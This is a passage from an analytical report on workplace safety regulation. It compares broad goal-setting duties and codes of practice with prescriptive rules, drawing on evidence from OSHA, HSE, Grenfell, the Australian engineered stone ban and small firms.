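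OSHA can rely on both kinds of law in the same case, so that the general duty clause still applies if a specific standard turns out not to cover what happened. After a death at a site in Grassy Butte, it accused Brigade Energy Services of breaking a standard on explosives or, in the alternative, the general duty clause. The proposed penalty, according to the OSHRC decision, was again $14,502.

These are individual cases, and there seems to be no published comparison of how often citations under the general duty clause and citations under specific standards are upheld when challenged. A raw comparison would be misleading anyway, because OSHA uses the clause mainly for hazards that no standard covers, which are newer or less well understood. If citations under the clause failed more often, the nature of the hazards might explain it as much as the clause's wording.

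The American experience still gives some support to advocates of precise rules, because proving the extra points takes OSHA real work. It is much weaker evidence against the British method, because under section 40 British prosecutors don't have to prove that a feasible precaution existed, as OSHA does. The commissioners also complained that employers couldn't tell what the clause required. An approved code on working in heat would have resolved that complaint and given OSHA a ready list of feasible measures.

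### Does inspection matter more than the wording?

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident. A factory that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not anyone inspects it. A researcher who compared injuries before and after the visit would credit the inspector with an improvement that was partly luck.

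California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The economists found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close.

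This study is better evidence than anything in HSE's statistics, because eligible workplaces were picked for inspection at random. It may understate the benefit of having inspectors, since firms that were not visited may also have behaved better for fear of a visit. However, every workplace in the study was under the same California law, which combined many detailed standards with a duty to write and follow an injury prevention programme. The study therefore measures the effect of inspections under that mixture, not the effect of changing the law. Inspections that enforced only a broad duty might achieve more or less.

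The wording of the law can also affect how many inspections a government can make on the same budget. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors who each spend 200 days a year on visits. If checking a list of precise rules takes half a day, they can make 40,000 visits a year. If judging what is reasonably practicable takes a whole day, they can make 20,000. Each longer visit would then need to prevent twice as many injuries as a shorter one to match the total. Longer visits might do so if they found dangers that were not on the list, but nobody has run a randomised trial comparing the two.

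Queensland's change of July 2018 comes closest to a test of the wording. The state turned its codes from evidence into a standard that firms had to match, while the same regulator kept inspecting. Simply comparing notices or convictions before and after would reveal little about the effect of the wording, though, because the state had created an offence of industrial manslaughter in October 2017 and later set up an independent office to prosecute safety cases. Any of these changes could have changed how inspectors or firms behaved.

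A more careful study would compare hazards that had a code with hazards that had none. If notices rose by 20 per cent for hazards with a code and 15 per cent for those without, the new status of codes could explain only about 5 percentage points of the increase. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Until somebody does, a legislator with a limited budget has better evidence for hiring inspectors than for redrafting a general duty as a set of rules.

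Inspection may also affect whether firms keep their promises to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied how American industrial plants complied with the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and corrected them. A company that signed up might improve its controls, or it might just want the lower penalty, so Short and Toffel tested which plants complied better after signing up.

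Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. The researchers concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

This evidence is weaker than California's because regulators did not choose at random which plants to watch. Closely watched plants may have faced other pressures to behave well, such as hostile neighbours or a worried head office. The evidence also concerns pollution, and promises to look for violations rather than codes of practice. But a code depends on similar good faith whenever a firm rejects the official method and vouches for its own. The finding about poor compliers suggests that a regulator should not give every firm that freedom on the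 same terms. It could let a firm with a good record choose its own method, and use an improvement notice to hold a repeat offender to the exact measures in the code.

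## How quickly codes and rules have kept up with change

The record only partly supports the claim that codes of practice keep up with new machines and new dangers better than rules do because a regulator can revise them without a new law. Some British codes have stood for twenty years, and one set of British regulations went from consultation to signature faster than a code did. An update can stall because nobody has written the new text, nobody with authority has approved it, or the people in charge do not want to change anything. Codes can save time on writing and approval, but the most harmful delays, over cladding on tall buildings in England and stone dust in Australia, came largely from unwillingness to act.

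### Britain's review of its codes

In his 2011 review of British safety law, Löfstedt wrote that HSE could update an approved code more easily than a regulation, and that codes left room for new technology without lowering standards. Most of the people he consulted valued the codes. But he found that some of the 53 codes were out of date and others were too long, technical and complex, and he recommended that HSE review them all. At a briefing in January 2012 he said, "Frankly, I don't understand it... and I'm a professor!", a remark that *Approved Codes Of Practice*, a note on the review by the law firm Clyde & Co, applied to many of the codes.

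When HSE opened a consultation in June 2012, it had reviewed 32 of the 52 codes it then had. According to CMS's *HSE Consultation On Proposals To Review HSE Approved Codes Of Practice* (2012), it planned to revise, merge or withdraw 15 of them by the end of 2013, and to make small changes or none to another 15 by the end of 2014. HSE had not yet reviewed the other 20, nearly two in five of the total, because it was still merging or amending the regulations behind them, according to SHP's *Management Regs ACoP up for withdrawal in streamlining proposals*.

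HSE also proposed a limit of 32 pages for all but exceptional codes. Clyde & Co reports that 70 per cent of respondents opposed any limit and wanted codes to be "as long as they need to be".

The most disputed proposal was to withdraw the code on managing health and safety, which explained how any employer should assess risks and organise its precautions. HSE thought it too general to serve as a code, because there was usually no single recommended method for it to describe, so employers could not be certain they had complied. SHP's *Opinion split on withdrawing Management Regs ACoP* reports that 112 of the 214 respondents who gave a view objected, some because they feared employers would think the law itself had changed. HSE went ahead, and the code lapsed on 31 July 2013, according to Burges Salmon's *HSE withdraw Management Regulations ACoP and Guidance* (2013).

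In *A dangerous gap in the regulatory framework*, Bibbings (2013) argued on behalf of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a charity, against withdrawing the code. The regulations only imply that employers must investigate accidents, while the code had said so explicitly. He expected employers to treat investigation as optional once only ordinary guidance covered it. Withdrawing an outdated code is quick, but it leaves a broad duty without an authoritative explanation.

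By the end of 2014 HSE had revised and republished 19 codes, withdrawn eight and merged nine into three, according to the UK Government's *A final progress report on implementation of health and safety reforms* (2015). That is 36 codes, or about one a month since Löfstedt's report. This is a respectable pace, especially as respondents had told HSE that getting the codes right mattered more than changing them quickly.

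HSE started updating its codes only after a government review. An earlier review, in 1994, had led to a promise to re-examine the codes' coverage, style and practical value. Yet in 2012 the code on workplaces, which covers matters such as lighting, ventilation and toilets, still did not reflect changes in the law since 1992. HSE consulted on a new text in *Workplace health, safety and welfare* (2013). It published the text that November, according to *Revised guidance to protect the health, safety and welfare of workers* (2013), which Lincolnshire County Council issued to its staff.

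HSE itself seems to have found approved codes slow to change. It proposed to split its code on legionella, a bacterium that spreads through water systems. The technical advice, which was the material most likely to go out of date, would move into online guidance that HSE could update more often.

### How long American standards took

The best figures on how long detailed rules take to produce come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010, from the first public sign of work to the final text. They took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, and ranged from 15 months to 19 years. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

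OSHA took almost six years to issue a standard on presence sensors for power presses. Under a British code, an employer could install a similar device, a light beam, at once. OSHA's scaffold standard took 19 years. GAO's Revae Moran told Safety+Health's *A delayed process* that such a delay "doesn't necessarily make sense", and that nobody had documented how OSHA's changing priorities had delayed its work.

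Research takes up much of the time OSHA needs to set a standard. American courts require the agency to show that a standard is technologically and economically feasible in each industry it affects, so staff have to find out how each one uses a chemical or a machine, mostly by visiting firms that agree to let them in. Preparing a survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. OSHA may then have to convene a panel of small businesses, and after it publishes a proposal, it holds hearings where opponents may cross-examine witnesses.

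Standards adopted quickly have had problems too. The quickest standard on GAO's list, an update of the limits on exposure to chemicals, took 15 months, and a court later struck it down. OSHA also moved fast in its first two years, when Congress let it adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedure. About 200 of those standards are still the basis for hundreds of its requirements, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since.

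OSHA still has no heat standard, seven years after it lost the case over the roofing worker who died in hot weather. It consulted small businesses in 2023, according to OSHA's *Previous Actions*, and published a proposal in August 2024. *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a supplementary proposal is due by December 2026 and final action in 2027. In the meantime, OSHA can use the general duty clause, and it has a heat enforcement programme, which Sidley's *Hot Off the Press* (2026) calls an important stopgap.

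### Comparing codes with regulations

OSHA's record exaggerates the advantage of codes, because most of its delays come from American procedure. A British minister can make a prescriptive regulation without proving that it is feasible in every industry. It is fairer to compare how long British codes and regulations took to get from public consultation to a finished text.

| Text | Consultation or proposal | Final text | Time |
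|---|---|---|---|
| Revised workplace code | June 2012 | November 2013 | 17 months |
| Construction regulations and code of 2007 | March 2005 | February 2007 | 23 months |
| Construction regulations of 2015 | March 2014 | January 2015 | 10 months |
| Average OSHA standard, 1981–2010 | – | – | 39 months |

The construction dates come from a chronology by HSE. The 2015 regulations took seven months less than the workplace code, and in 2007 HSE finished a code and its regulations in the same month because it had prepared them together. These three British examples show that a code is not always the faster option, but they are too few to establish an average. The timings also exclude work before consultation, which for the 2015 regulations had begun by December 2011.

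Construction has had no approved code on this subject since 2015. In 2014, HSE proposed replacing the old code with guidance, but only 33 per cent of respondents agreed, according to Construction Management (2014). HSE's board then ordered a new, shorter code. The old code lapsed in April 2015 with the regulations it explained, when the government was still promising a replacement for later that year.

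In November 2015, however, most members of the industry's advisory committee decided that a code was unnecessary. McCale (2016) reports that one reason was that they thought amending a code would take too long to keep up with changes in practice and new inventions. People usually make this objection to rules. Members who wanted a code replied that it was the only definitive benchmark for compliance. Three trade unions still wanted one, according to Cedrec, but HSE's *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015) was still only guidance in 2026.

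### Waiting for approval

British regulations set two limits on the lead in a worker's blood: an action level, at which the employer must investigate and reduce the worker's exposure, and a higher suspension level, at which the worker normally has to stop working with lead. According to HSE's *The Control of Lead at Work Regulations (2002)* (2026), these limits have not changed for over 25 years, although there is now evidence that lower ones would prevent more illness. The code that explains them, HSE's *Control of lead at work (Third edition)* (2002), is almost as old. In 2012 HSE classed it as needing small changes or none.

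In November 2024 HSE's board agreed to ask a minister for permission to consult informally about new limits, according to its minutes (HSE, 2024). The informal survey came in June 2025 (HSE's *COSHH* bulletin, 2025) and the formal consultation in March 2026. For most workers, HSE proposes to cut the action level from 50 micrograms per decilitre to 20 in October 2027 and to 10 in October 2029. The first new limit would take effect nearly three years after the board's decision.

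The code cannot change before the regulations do, because the limits are in the regulations, and HSE plans to update the two together. Careful employers did not have to wait for new limits, since the regulations also require them to prevent exposure to lead or, where that is not reasonably practicable, to control it. The board heard that many of the employers affected by the proposed limits for women who could have children were already meeting them. The workers who lose most from the delay are probably those whose employers do no more than meet the fixed limits.

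Approving a code that has already been published can take months. In December 2025, Safe Work Australia, the national body that drafts model safety laws, published a model code on elevating work platforms, which are machines such as cherry pickers and scissor lifts that raise people to work at height. A model code has no legal standing in a state until that state approves it. New South Wales was the first state to approve this one, in July 2026, about seven months after publication, according to Hire and Rental News' *SafeWork NSW approves EWP Code of Practice* (2026).

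The quickest state took seven months to approve a text that was already written, long enough for an AI company to replace its leading model. There was some reason for care, because section 26A took effect in New South Wales in the same month and gave the state's codes more force.

Regulators can warn people sooner than they can change a code. In November 2022 HSE heard of a design flaw in one manufacturer's platforms. The flaw became much more dangerous when operators followed a practice that British training bodies promoted. HSE alerted the industry while it was still pursuing the manufacturer, a process that took up to two years.

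### Removing the two-metre rule

British construction law used to impose a general duty to prevent falls and also required employers to select and use particular types of equipment for anyone working two metres or more above the ground. When the Health and Safety Commission consulted on the two-metre rule in 2004, the industry split about evenly over whether to keep it, and the Commission dropped it.

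The Work at Height Regulations 2005 apply at any height from which a fall could injure somebody. Employers must avoid work at height where they can, for example by having the job done from the ground. Otherwise they must use equipment or other measures to prevent falls, and if some risk remains, they must reduce the distance and consequences of a fall. The Commission wanted employers to consider low falls as well as high ones and to choose equipment that suited the job.

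Löfstedt thought later injury figures supported the change. In 2010/11, falls from below two metres caused 2,949 major injuries, while falls from above that height caused 475. The old threshold had therefore left out the heights at which 86 per cent of these injuries happened.

These figures do not show that the new regulations made anyone safer, because they come from a single year after the change. They also say nothing about how dangerous an hour's work is at each height. Suppose people spend 100 hours working below two metres for every hour they spend above it. The injury rate per hour would then be about 16 times higher above two metres, since

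475 ÷ (2,949 ÷ 100) ≈ 16.

If so, extra precautions above two metres made good sense, even though most injuries happened lower down.

An evaluation of the regulations gives better but mixed evidence. Many employers had changed how they managed work at height, and some had provided new access or safety equipment. But few managers could correctly define working at height, and very few understood what the law required. Anyone could apply the old threshold with a tape measure, but some employers complained that under the new law they might have to treat the bottom rung of a stepladder as a workplace at height.

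Löfstedt reported in 2013 that HSE had reviewed the regulations and concluded that people were misreading them. HSE wrote a simpler guide, and visits to its web page rose from about 127,000 to 187,000 in a year. The visits suggest interest, but they don't show whether readers understood the regulations. HSE's list of codes and legal guidance still has no title on work at height, so employers never got an approved code to replace the clear number they gave up.

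Even good guidance may not change what firms do. Many offices had every kettle and microwave tested once a year, although the law did not require it, and HSE estimated that this wasted up to £30 million annually. HSE published clearer guidance in April 2012. A short evaluation later found that 42 per cent of the businesses interviewed knew about the guidance, but many of those had carried on testing as before because it was the easiest way to feel sure that their appliances were safe.

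### Approved Document B before the Grenfell fire

England's building regulations also set goals, such as requiring external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The government's Approved Document B gives practical advice on meeting the fire safety requirements. As with a British safety code, departing from it is not in itself an offence, but a court may count a departure against a builder, or compliance in the builder's favour.

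In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. After the inquests, in March 2013, the coroner wrote to the Secretary of State, Eric Pickles. She had found Approved Document B very difficult to use, and recommended a review to produce clear guidance on how fire spreads over the outside of a building. Pickles replied in May that the government expected to publish a new edition in 2016/17.

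It had not appeared by 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the government had known of the danger long before the Lakanal House fire. After a fire spread up the outside of a block of flats in Irvine, Scotland, in 1999, a parliamentary committee called for stricter control of cladding. In 2001 the government paid for large-scale tests in which panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. The department responsible did not publish the results or tighten its guidance. It continued to accept panels that met a standard called Class 0, which was based on tests of small samples that revealed little about how a whole wall would burn.

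Clarifying the text would have taken some technical work, but four years was ample time to issue at least an interim warning. The need for approval does not explain the delay, because the minister who received the coroner's letter was also responsible for approving the document, and no vote in Parliament was needed. The inquiry blamed a department so committed to cutting regulation that it delayed or ignored even matters affecting people's lives. It also found that the department had left too much to one relatively junior official.

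The broad duty did cover the danger. In 2019 the inquiry's first report found that the tower's walls did not meet the requirement to resist the spread of fire. Supporters of goal-setting law can fairly point out that the builders broke the law regardless of the guidance. But designers, builders and inspectors had treated Class 0 as good enough, so the outdated guidance weakened the duty in practice. The inquiry recommended that every section of the document carry a warning that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

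The government then turned to a prescriptive rule, banning combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall from December 2018. The ban took effect 18 months after the fire, while the clarification the coroner had asked for was still unfinished after four years.

### Engineered stone in Australia

Engineered stone, made of crushed quartz and resin, became popular in Australian kitchens in the early 2000s. It can contain more than 90 per cent crystalline silica, far more than granite or marble. Workers who cut or grind it without water or good ventilation breathe in a fine dust that causes silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs.

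When doctors reported the first Australian case of silicosis linked to engineered stone in 2015, employers already had a general duty to protect their workers and had to keep silica dust in the air below a fixed limit. Queensland's government issued an urgent warning in September 2018, after a cluster of workers had claimed compensation. It brought in a code for the stone benchtop industry in October 2019, and Safe Work Australia published a national model code two years later.

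By then many workers were ill. The federal government's National Dust Disease Taskforce reported in 2021 that nearly one in four engineered stone workers who had been in the trade since before 2018 had silicosis or another disease caused by silica dust.

In 2023 Safe Work Australia recommended a complete ban on engineered stone. It had found that businesses persistently failed to follow the law and that regulators did not enforce it well enough. It also rejected a ban limited to products with a high silica content, because there was no evidence that a lower content would be safe. Ministers agreed in December 2023, and the ban on making, supplying, processing and installing engineered stone benchtops, panels and slabs began on 1 July 2024.

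The national code took about six years from the first reported case, and the ban took under seven months from the ministers' decision. Ministers reached that decision eight years after the first case, so the comparison does not show that bans are generally faster. But a ban needs much less drafting than a code. This one did not have to specify how much water a saw should use, how to test a mask or how often to X-ray a worker's chest.

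The law's wording allowed inspectors to enforce the general duty from the start. Section 26A also required Queensland's firms to match their state's code from the day it took effect. An earlier code and more inspections might have spared many workers, but might not have been enough in a trade made up largely of small workshops, where a few minutes of dry cutting can be dangerous and an inspector may visit once in several years. Part of the cost of the ban fell on workshops that had controlled their dust properly and could no longer sell the product.

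### Deadlines and compulsory reviews

A legislature can try to overcome a regulator's unwillingness to act by setting a deadline. Congress or the courts set deadlines for nine of the 58 American standards that GAO studied. Those nine took 55 months on average, so the other 49 averaged about 100. The deadlines may not account for all of the difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some of its usual procedures for at least three of the nine.

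Another option is to require regular reviews. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that their work on air pollution had benefited from a statutory duty to set certain standards and review them regularly, a duty that OSHA does not have. Britain's construction regulations of 2015 required a review, and HSE completed it in 2019 and recommended keeping the regulations. The 1974 Act sets no review date for approved codes, which helps explain how one could go two decades without a proper update.

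A review date would have forced the department to explain in public why it was doing nothing about the 2001 cladding tests. It would not have guaranteed better guidance, since a minister who dislikes regulation can review a document and leave it unchanged. Legislatures can also move their own deadlines, as the EU has done with its rules on high-risk AI.

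## How small firms have coped

Even an up-to-date code is no use to a café owner who has never heard of it. Supporters of goal-setting law say broad duties suit a small business, because it can take the few precautions its work needs and ignore those that matter only in a factory. Critics say small-business owners have no safety adviser, can't tell what is "reasonably practicable" and would rather have a list. Research on how owners understand the law mostly supports the critics. The evidence on cost is weaker, and there is very little evidence on which kind of law makes a small workplace safer.

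### What caterers thought the law required

British food law once applied both methods to the same kitchens. Regulations made in 1995 required washbasins with hot and cold running water, and set a limit of 8°C for storing chilled food in which dangerous bacteria could grow. They also required owners to carry out a "hazard analysis", which meant identifying the steps in the business that were critical to food safety and setting up, maintaining and reviewing procedures to control them. The hazard analysis requirement was a management-based rule, much like the duty to assess risks at work.

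Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied how some 80 catering businesses in England and Wales dealt with these requirements. They read the local council's file on each business, interviewed the owner and inspected the premises, so they did not have to rely on the owner's account alone. Surveys of small firms often provide much weaker evidence, and one that they cite got only 15 replies from the 875 firms it contacted.

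A quarter of the businesses had never heard of hazard analysis. A third of the others had a written one, and only about half of those had ever reviewed it. That leaves about one business in eight with a written analysis that anyone had looked at again, since

0.75 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.125.

The law did not require a written analysis, so some of the other owners may have analysed their hazards without writing anything down. But about 42 per cent of owners did not understand what hazard analysis was or how to do it.

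All the businesses with written plans had received help from a council inspector or a paid consultant. Inspectors often provided a checklist, and the owners who followed it saw the plan as the inspector's responsibility. Yapp and Fairman treat hazard analysis as a form of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and an agency approves them. In these kitchens, however, the inspector in effect wrote the rules for the business to approve.

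The caterers also thought compliance meant finishing the jobs on the inspector's list, whereas regulators and academics think of it as something a business does continuously, by checking and correcting its own work. More than two-thirds of the caterers waited for somebody else, usually the inspector, to tell them what the law required and where they fell short.

The regulations required owners to keep their premises clean and in good repair. This duty was easy to understand, but many owners still relied on the inspector to tell them which parts were dirty or needed repair. One publican compared it to living in an untidy house, where you stop noticing the mess until a visitor mentions the dirty walls. Plainer wording would have done little to help owners notice such problems.

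Borley and Page's *A reflection on the current local authority led regulation model* reports that Fairman and Yapp have argued elsewhere that small firms should not regulate themselves, because they don't know what they need to do until an inspector tells them. The catering study supports this view, although it is 20 years old, concerns food hygiene rather than accidents, and did not include large companies for comparison. Size does seem to matter. Only 16 per cent of the businesses had effective management systems, and most of those employed more than 50 people.

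### Precise rules had problems too

The caterers also ignored rules that anyone could understand. A thermometer will show whether a fridge is above 8°C, but the more experienced caterers were reluctant to check temperatures with standard equipment. One publican preferred "the finger test". The owners of another pub could not see why they had to replace cracked floor tiles when they did not prepare food on the floor.

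Nearly two-thirds of the businesses disagreed with something an inspector had required, because they thought it had nothing to do with hygiene. In 83 per cent, Yapp and Fairman found that the owner distrusted the inspectors and the law enough to disregard some requirements deliberately. Inconsistent inspection made this worse. An inspector told one bakery to put flyscreens over all its windows. The bakery had not done so by the next inspection, and nobody mentioned it again.

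The researchers concluded that most of these businesses failed to comply because they lacked knowledge, trust and proper management. Few of the owners had calculated that breaking the law would pay. Many seemed to object on principle, but their objections often came from a poor understanding of how food becomes unsafe. Prosecuting owners who don't realise that anything is wrong is unlikely to improve matters, and owners did not connect action against other local firms with their own breaches.

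Three-quarters of the businesses felt a legal duty to comply, often even when they disagreed with the requirement, while only 9 per cent felt a moral one. So a clear instruction has some influence on most owners. Explaining the requirements may help too, because businesses whose owners had attended a hazard analysis seminar or received an advisory visit had put more of them into practice. Keen owners are more likely to go to seminars, though, so the seminars may not explain all of the difference.

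The evidence from workplace safety law supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. Löfstedt found that many small businesses had trouble interpreting "reasonably practicable", partly because they are less likely to employ a safety professional, and that they risked taking too many precautions or too few. He relied largely on more than 250 responses to a call for evidence and over 30 meetings. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted to keep the phrase, but most of them did not run small firms. Borley and Page complain that government reviews of this kind drew mainly on the views of large multinational companies. This is a little unfair to Löfstedt, since the Federation of Small Businesses and the Forum of Private Business both contributed, but a trade body's submission can't show what owners do day to day.

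### What compliance costs a small firm

Löfstedt's review collects several figures on cost, which come from different places and measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 hours and just over £350 a year | Administration under one set of regulations, for the average business of any size | A government exercise to measure administrative burdens |
| £341 per employee in small organisations, £37 in large ones | Action to manage the risks of lifting and carrying | A report that Löfstedt cites |
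| Almost six times more per employee in small firms | Risk assessments | The same report |
| About one working day a month | Compliance by small businesses | Earlier research, which Borley and Page describe as covering regulation generally |
| 53 per cent | Small businesses that found safety regulation extremely or fairly burdensome | A British Chambers of Commerce survey of 2,000 firms |

The 20 hours is an average for all businesses, though people sometimes quote it as the burden on small firms. It covers the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which require every employer to assess risks.

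Some of the other figures are unreliable. Löfstedt repeats a survey finding that small and medium-sized companies together spend over £2 million a year on health and safety. Britain had about 3.8 million such businesses in 2002, so this would be roughly 50p each, which can't be right. Borley and Page quote an estimate that these firms spend over £1.4 billion on paid advice, or about £370 each, though some of that may concern other kinds of regulation.

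The difference in cost per employee is easier to believe, because much of the work is the same for a firm of any size. If reading the regulations and writing an assessment took every firm 20 hours, that would be four hours per worker in a firm of five and less than two and a half minutes per worker in a firm of 500. The larger firm has more hazards to assess and will spend longer in total, but not a hundred times longer.

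A small firm would have the same disadvantage under prescriptive rules, because somebody would still have to read them. None of the figures shows whether a broad duty costs more or less than a precise rule.

Goals save small firms money only if the owner knows which precautions to leave out. Many do not, so they pay for advice or do too much. Small firms complained that the system was so complex that they turned to consultants, who then recommended things the law did not require. Löfstedt found businesses writing or buying long risk assessments that covered every conceivable danger, which sometimes drew effort away from controlling the serious ones. Some consultants also told small organisations to keep very large numbers of records in case somebody sued them. The offices that had their kettles tested every year were likewise paying to be sure they had done enough.

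The cost of a regulation also depends partly on how capable the owner is of managing it, according to *Small business owner's capability to manage regulation and its relationship with compliance* (2011), which draws on interviews with 111 owners. A former site engineer who starts a building firm may be able to meet a broad duty cheaply, while someone who has just bought a launderette may have to pay for help with the same duty. An earlier study for HSE, *Cultural influences on health and safety attitudes and behaviour in small businesses* (Vickers, Baldock and colleagues, 2003), investigated how culture affects what small firms do about safety.

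Löfstedt suggests that the more prescriptive style of much European law "may have helped small businesses", because they often welcome certainty, but he offers no data. European law did not always provide certainty, since the regulations behind the 20 hours of administration implement a European directive.

### Using a code as a rule

An approved code can give small firms a list to follow without imposing it on other firms. Suppose a code on lifting says that a bakery should move heavy trays of dough by trolley. A bakery with eight staff treats the code as a rule and meets its legal duty by buying two trolleys, without giving the matter more thought. A bread manufacturer with its own engineers uses the freedom that the law allows and meets the same duty by installing a conveyor, so that nobody lifts the trays at all.

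Löfstedt valued codes partly because he thought they could reduce uncertainty and excessive precautions in small and medium-sized firms. The small bakery would be surer of its position somewhere with a safe harbour, such as Victoria.

A code has to be short and specific enough for a small bakery to use. Löfstedt wanted HSE's code on managing health and safety rewritten with small firms in mind, but HSE withdrew it instead. HSE does publish simpler material, including example risk assessments, a basic guide for lower-risk businesses and online tools for offices and shops. These are probably more useful to a shopkeeper than the old code was, but they don't have a code's standing in court.

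The caterers' record on training suggests that a clear text is not enough. The hygiene regulations were vague, requiring supervision and training to suit each person's work. An official industry guide was more specific, advising that staff who handled high-risk foods should have basic formal training within three months of starting. Many owners still did not send anyone, because courses cost money and staff soon left. Councils had to take the guide into account, but it had no legal force, so an approved code might have worked better. Owners would also have had to know about the code, and almost half of small and medium-sized firms do not actively look for health and safety guidance, according to a survey that Borley and Page cite.

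### Inspectors as advisers

For many small firms, an inspector turns a broad duty into a list of tasks. Fewer visits may therefore affect them more than they affect large companies, whose own safety staff can read the code.

Borley and Page report that local councils cut their proactive health and safety inspections by 77 per cent after HSE issued new guidance. The guidance left councils unable to make proactive visits to low-risk and medium-risk workplaces, so they had to wait for a complaint, an accident or another sign of trouble. Borley and Page do not give the years or the number of inspections before the fall, but Löfstedt's figures allow a rough illustration. He reported that council officers made about 196,000 visits a year and were responsible for more than a million workplaces, which is one visit to each workplace about every five years. If all those visits fell by 77 per cent,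 the gap would grow to about 22 years, and an owner who thinks that compliance means finishing the inspector's list would wait that long for a new one.

There is a reasonable case for fewer council inspections. Löfstedt pointed out that the places HSE considered too safe to inspect could still be more dangerous than many shops and offices that councils visited regularly. He wanted HSE to direct all inspections towards the greatest risks. Borley and Page respond that more than half of recent deaths in workplaces under HSE happened where it no longer made proactive visits. Those workplaces may employ most of the workforce, so the death rate per worker would be a better test of whether HSE chose the right places.

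Borley and Page also interviewed ten owners and managers of small businesses in Peterborough. All ten welcomed inspectors' support. They wanted frequent visits to continue, thought fewer visits would mean more accidents, and said they lacked the skills and time to regulate themselves. But the researchers approached people in person and looked for those who wanted to share their views, so the sample probably left out owners who avoid inspectors. One publican in the catering study admitted trying to keep hygiene inspectors away for as long as possible.

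An inspector who can prosecute may also find it hard to be a trusted adviser. Research published by HSE (2016) found that small firms likely to be inspected saw HSE as a rather threatening body there to "govern and police". Firms that knew HSE mainly through its website saw it as remote but benign. Some wanted a middle way in which HSE worked with them as a partner. In another survey, cited by Borley and Page, only 4 per cent of businesses said they would go to a council inspector for guidance, although the caterers had relied on inspectors for almost everything. Owners may welcome advice during a visit they can't avoid, but still not invite an inspector who might notice a different breach.

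A government can separate advice from enforcement. Löfstedt admired a Scottish scheme, funded by the health service, that offered free and confidential workplace visits. But an owner who doesn't know about a danger has no reason to ask for a visit. An inspector can arrive uninvited, give advice first, and issue a notice if the owner ignores it.

Evidence that inspection works also comes largely from bigger workplaces. A review for HSE by the consultancy Greenstreet Berman, described in Brightmine's *Pick 'n' mix*, found general agreement that HSE's traditional methods were effective in traditional industries and large organisations, categories that exclude many small firms.

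### Whether small firms are any safer

Löfstedt reports earlier research showing that small firms tend to have more accidents than larger ones. Many small firms work in dangerous trades such as construction, which may explain part of the difference. Large and small firms were subject to the same law, so the comparison cannot show whether precise rules would have protected people in small firms better. No study seems to compare injuries in small firms under the two kinds of law.

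Owners of small firms can't easily learn from their own experience. Löfstedt puts the rate of accidents in a small business at one every 14 years. If a new guard halved that rate to one every 28 years, the owner would have to run the business for most of a lifetime to notice the improvement. A regulator with records from thousands of workplaces could see it within a year or two. This is a good argument for having the regulator specify the precaution, in a code or a rule, wherever many small firms face the same danger.

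Workers can make up for some of what the owner doesn't know. One study that Löfstedt cites found up to 50 per cent fewer injuries in workplaces with safety representatives and joint safety committees than in those with no means of consulting staff. But many small firms have no recognised union and no formal arrangement of this kind. Sweden uses roving representatives, who visit small workplaces, and a British pilot in 2003 suggested that a similar scheme could help employers and employees. Löfstedt decided against such a scheme because of the likely cost and the risk of adding another layer of overcautious advice.

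Borley and Page mention some evidence that accident rates fall when focused regulations require even small firms to have formal safety systems. This goes against the idea that small firms do best when the law leaves them alone. It also suggests that small firms can manage a planning duty if its subject is narrow enough, whereas hazard analysis required caterers to think about the whole business.

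### New Zealand's line at 20 workers

Besides creating a safe harbour, New Zealand's 2026 amendment gives small firms less to do. According to WorkSafe, businesses with fewer than 20 workers will have to manage only their "critical risks" from April 2027. Larger businesses will still have to manage all their risks, with the critical ones first.

A risk is critical if it comes from a hazard listed in a schedule to the Act, or from any other hazard likely to cause death, a notifiable injury, illness or incident, or a listed occupational disease. "Likely" refers to what would happen if something went wrong, not to the chance that it will. A gas explosion in a café kitchen is therefore a critical risk, even if very improbable, because it would probably kill or badly injure someone. A low cupboard door that staff bump their heads on every week probably isn't a critical risk.

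The best argument for the change is that an owner has limited time for safety. A café owner with 20 hours a year does better to spend them on the gas supply than on a document that also covers the cupboard door. Löfstedt had found British firms making that mistake. The change could also reduce the cost per worker in small firms without removing protection against the worst accidents.

Löfstedt argued that legal requirements should depend on the level of risk, not the size of the firm, and that governments should help small firms with better guidance and support. New Zealand's law partly meets his objection, because a roofing firm with five workers must still prevent falls. Workers in small firms could lose out when their problems are common and painful but not critical. A warehouse worker's sore back might be one such problem, and a small employer would have less reason to address it than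 a larger one.

Löfstedt favoured a narrower exemption, for self-employed people whose work could not harm anyone else. He expected it to cover about a million people, though he admitted that the law put little burden on them. In 2009, a group advising the European Commission suggested excusing very small firms in low-risk work from writing down their risk assessments, while still requiring them to assess the risks. That would save paperwork without reducing anyone's protection.

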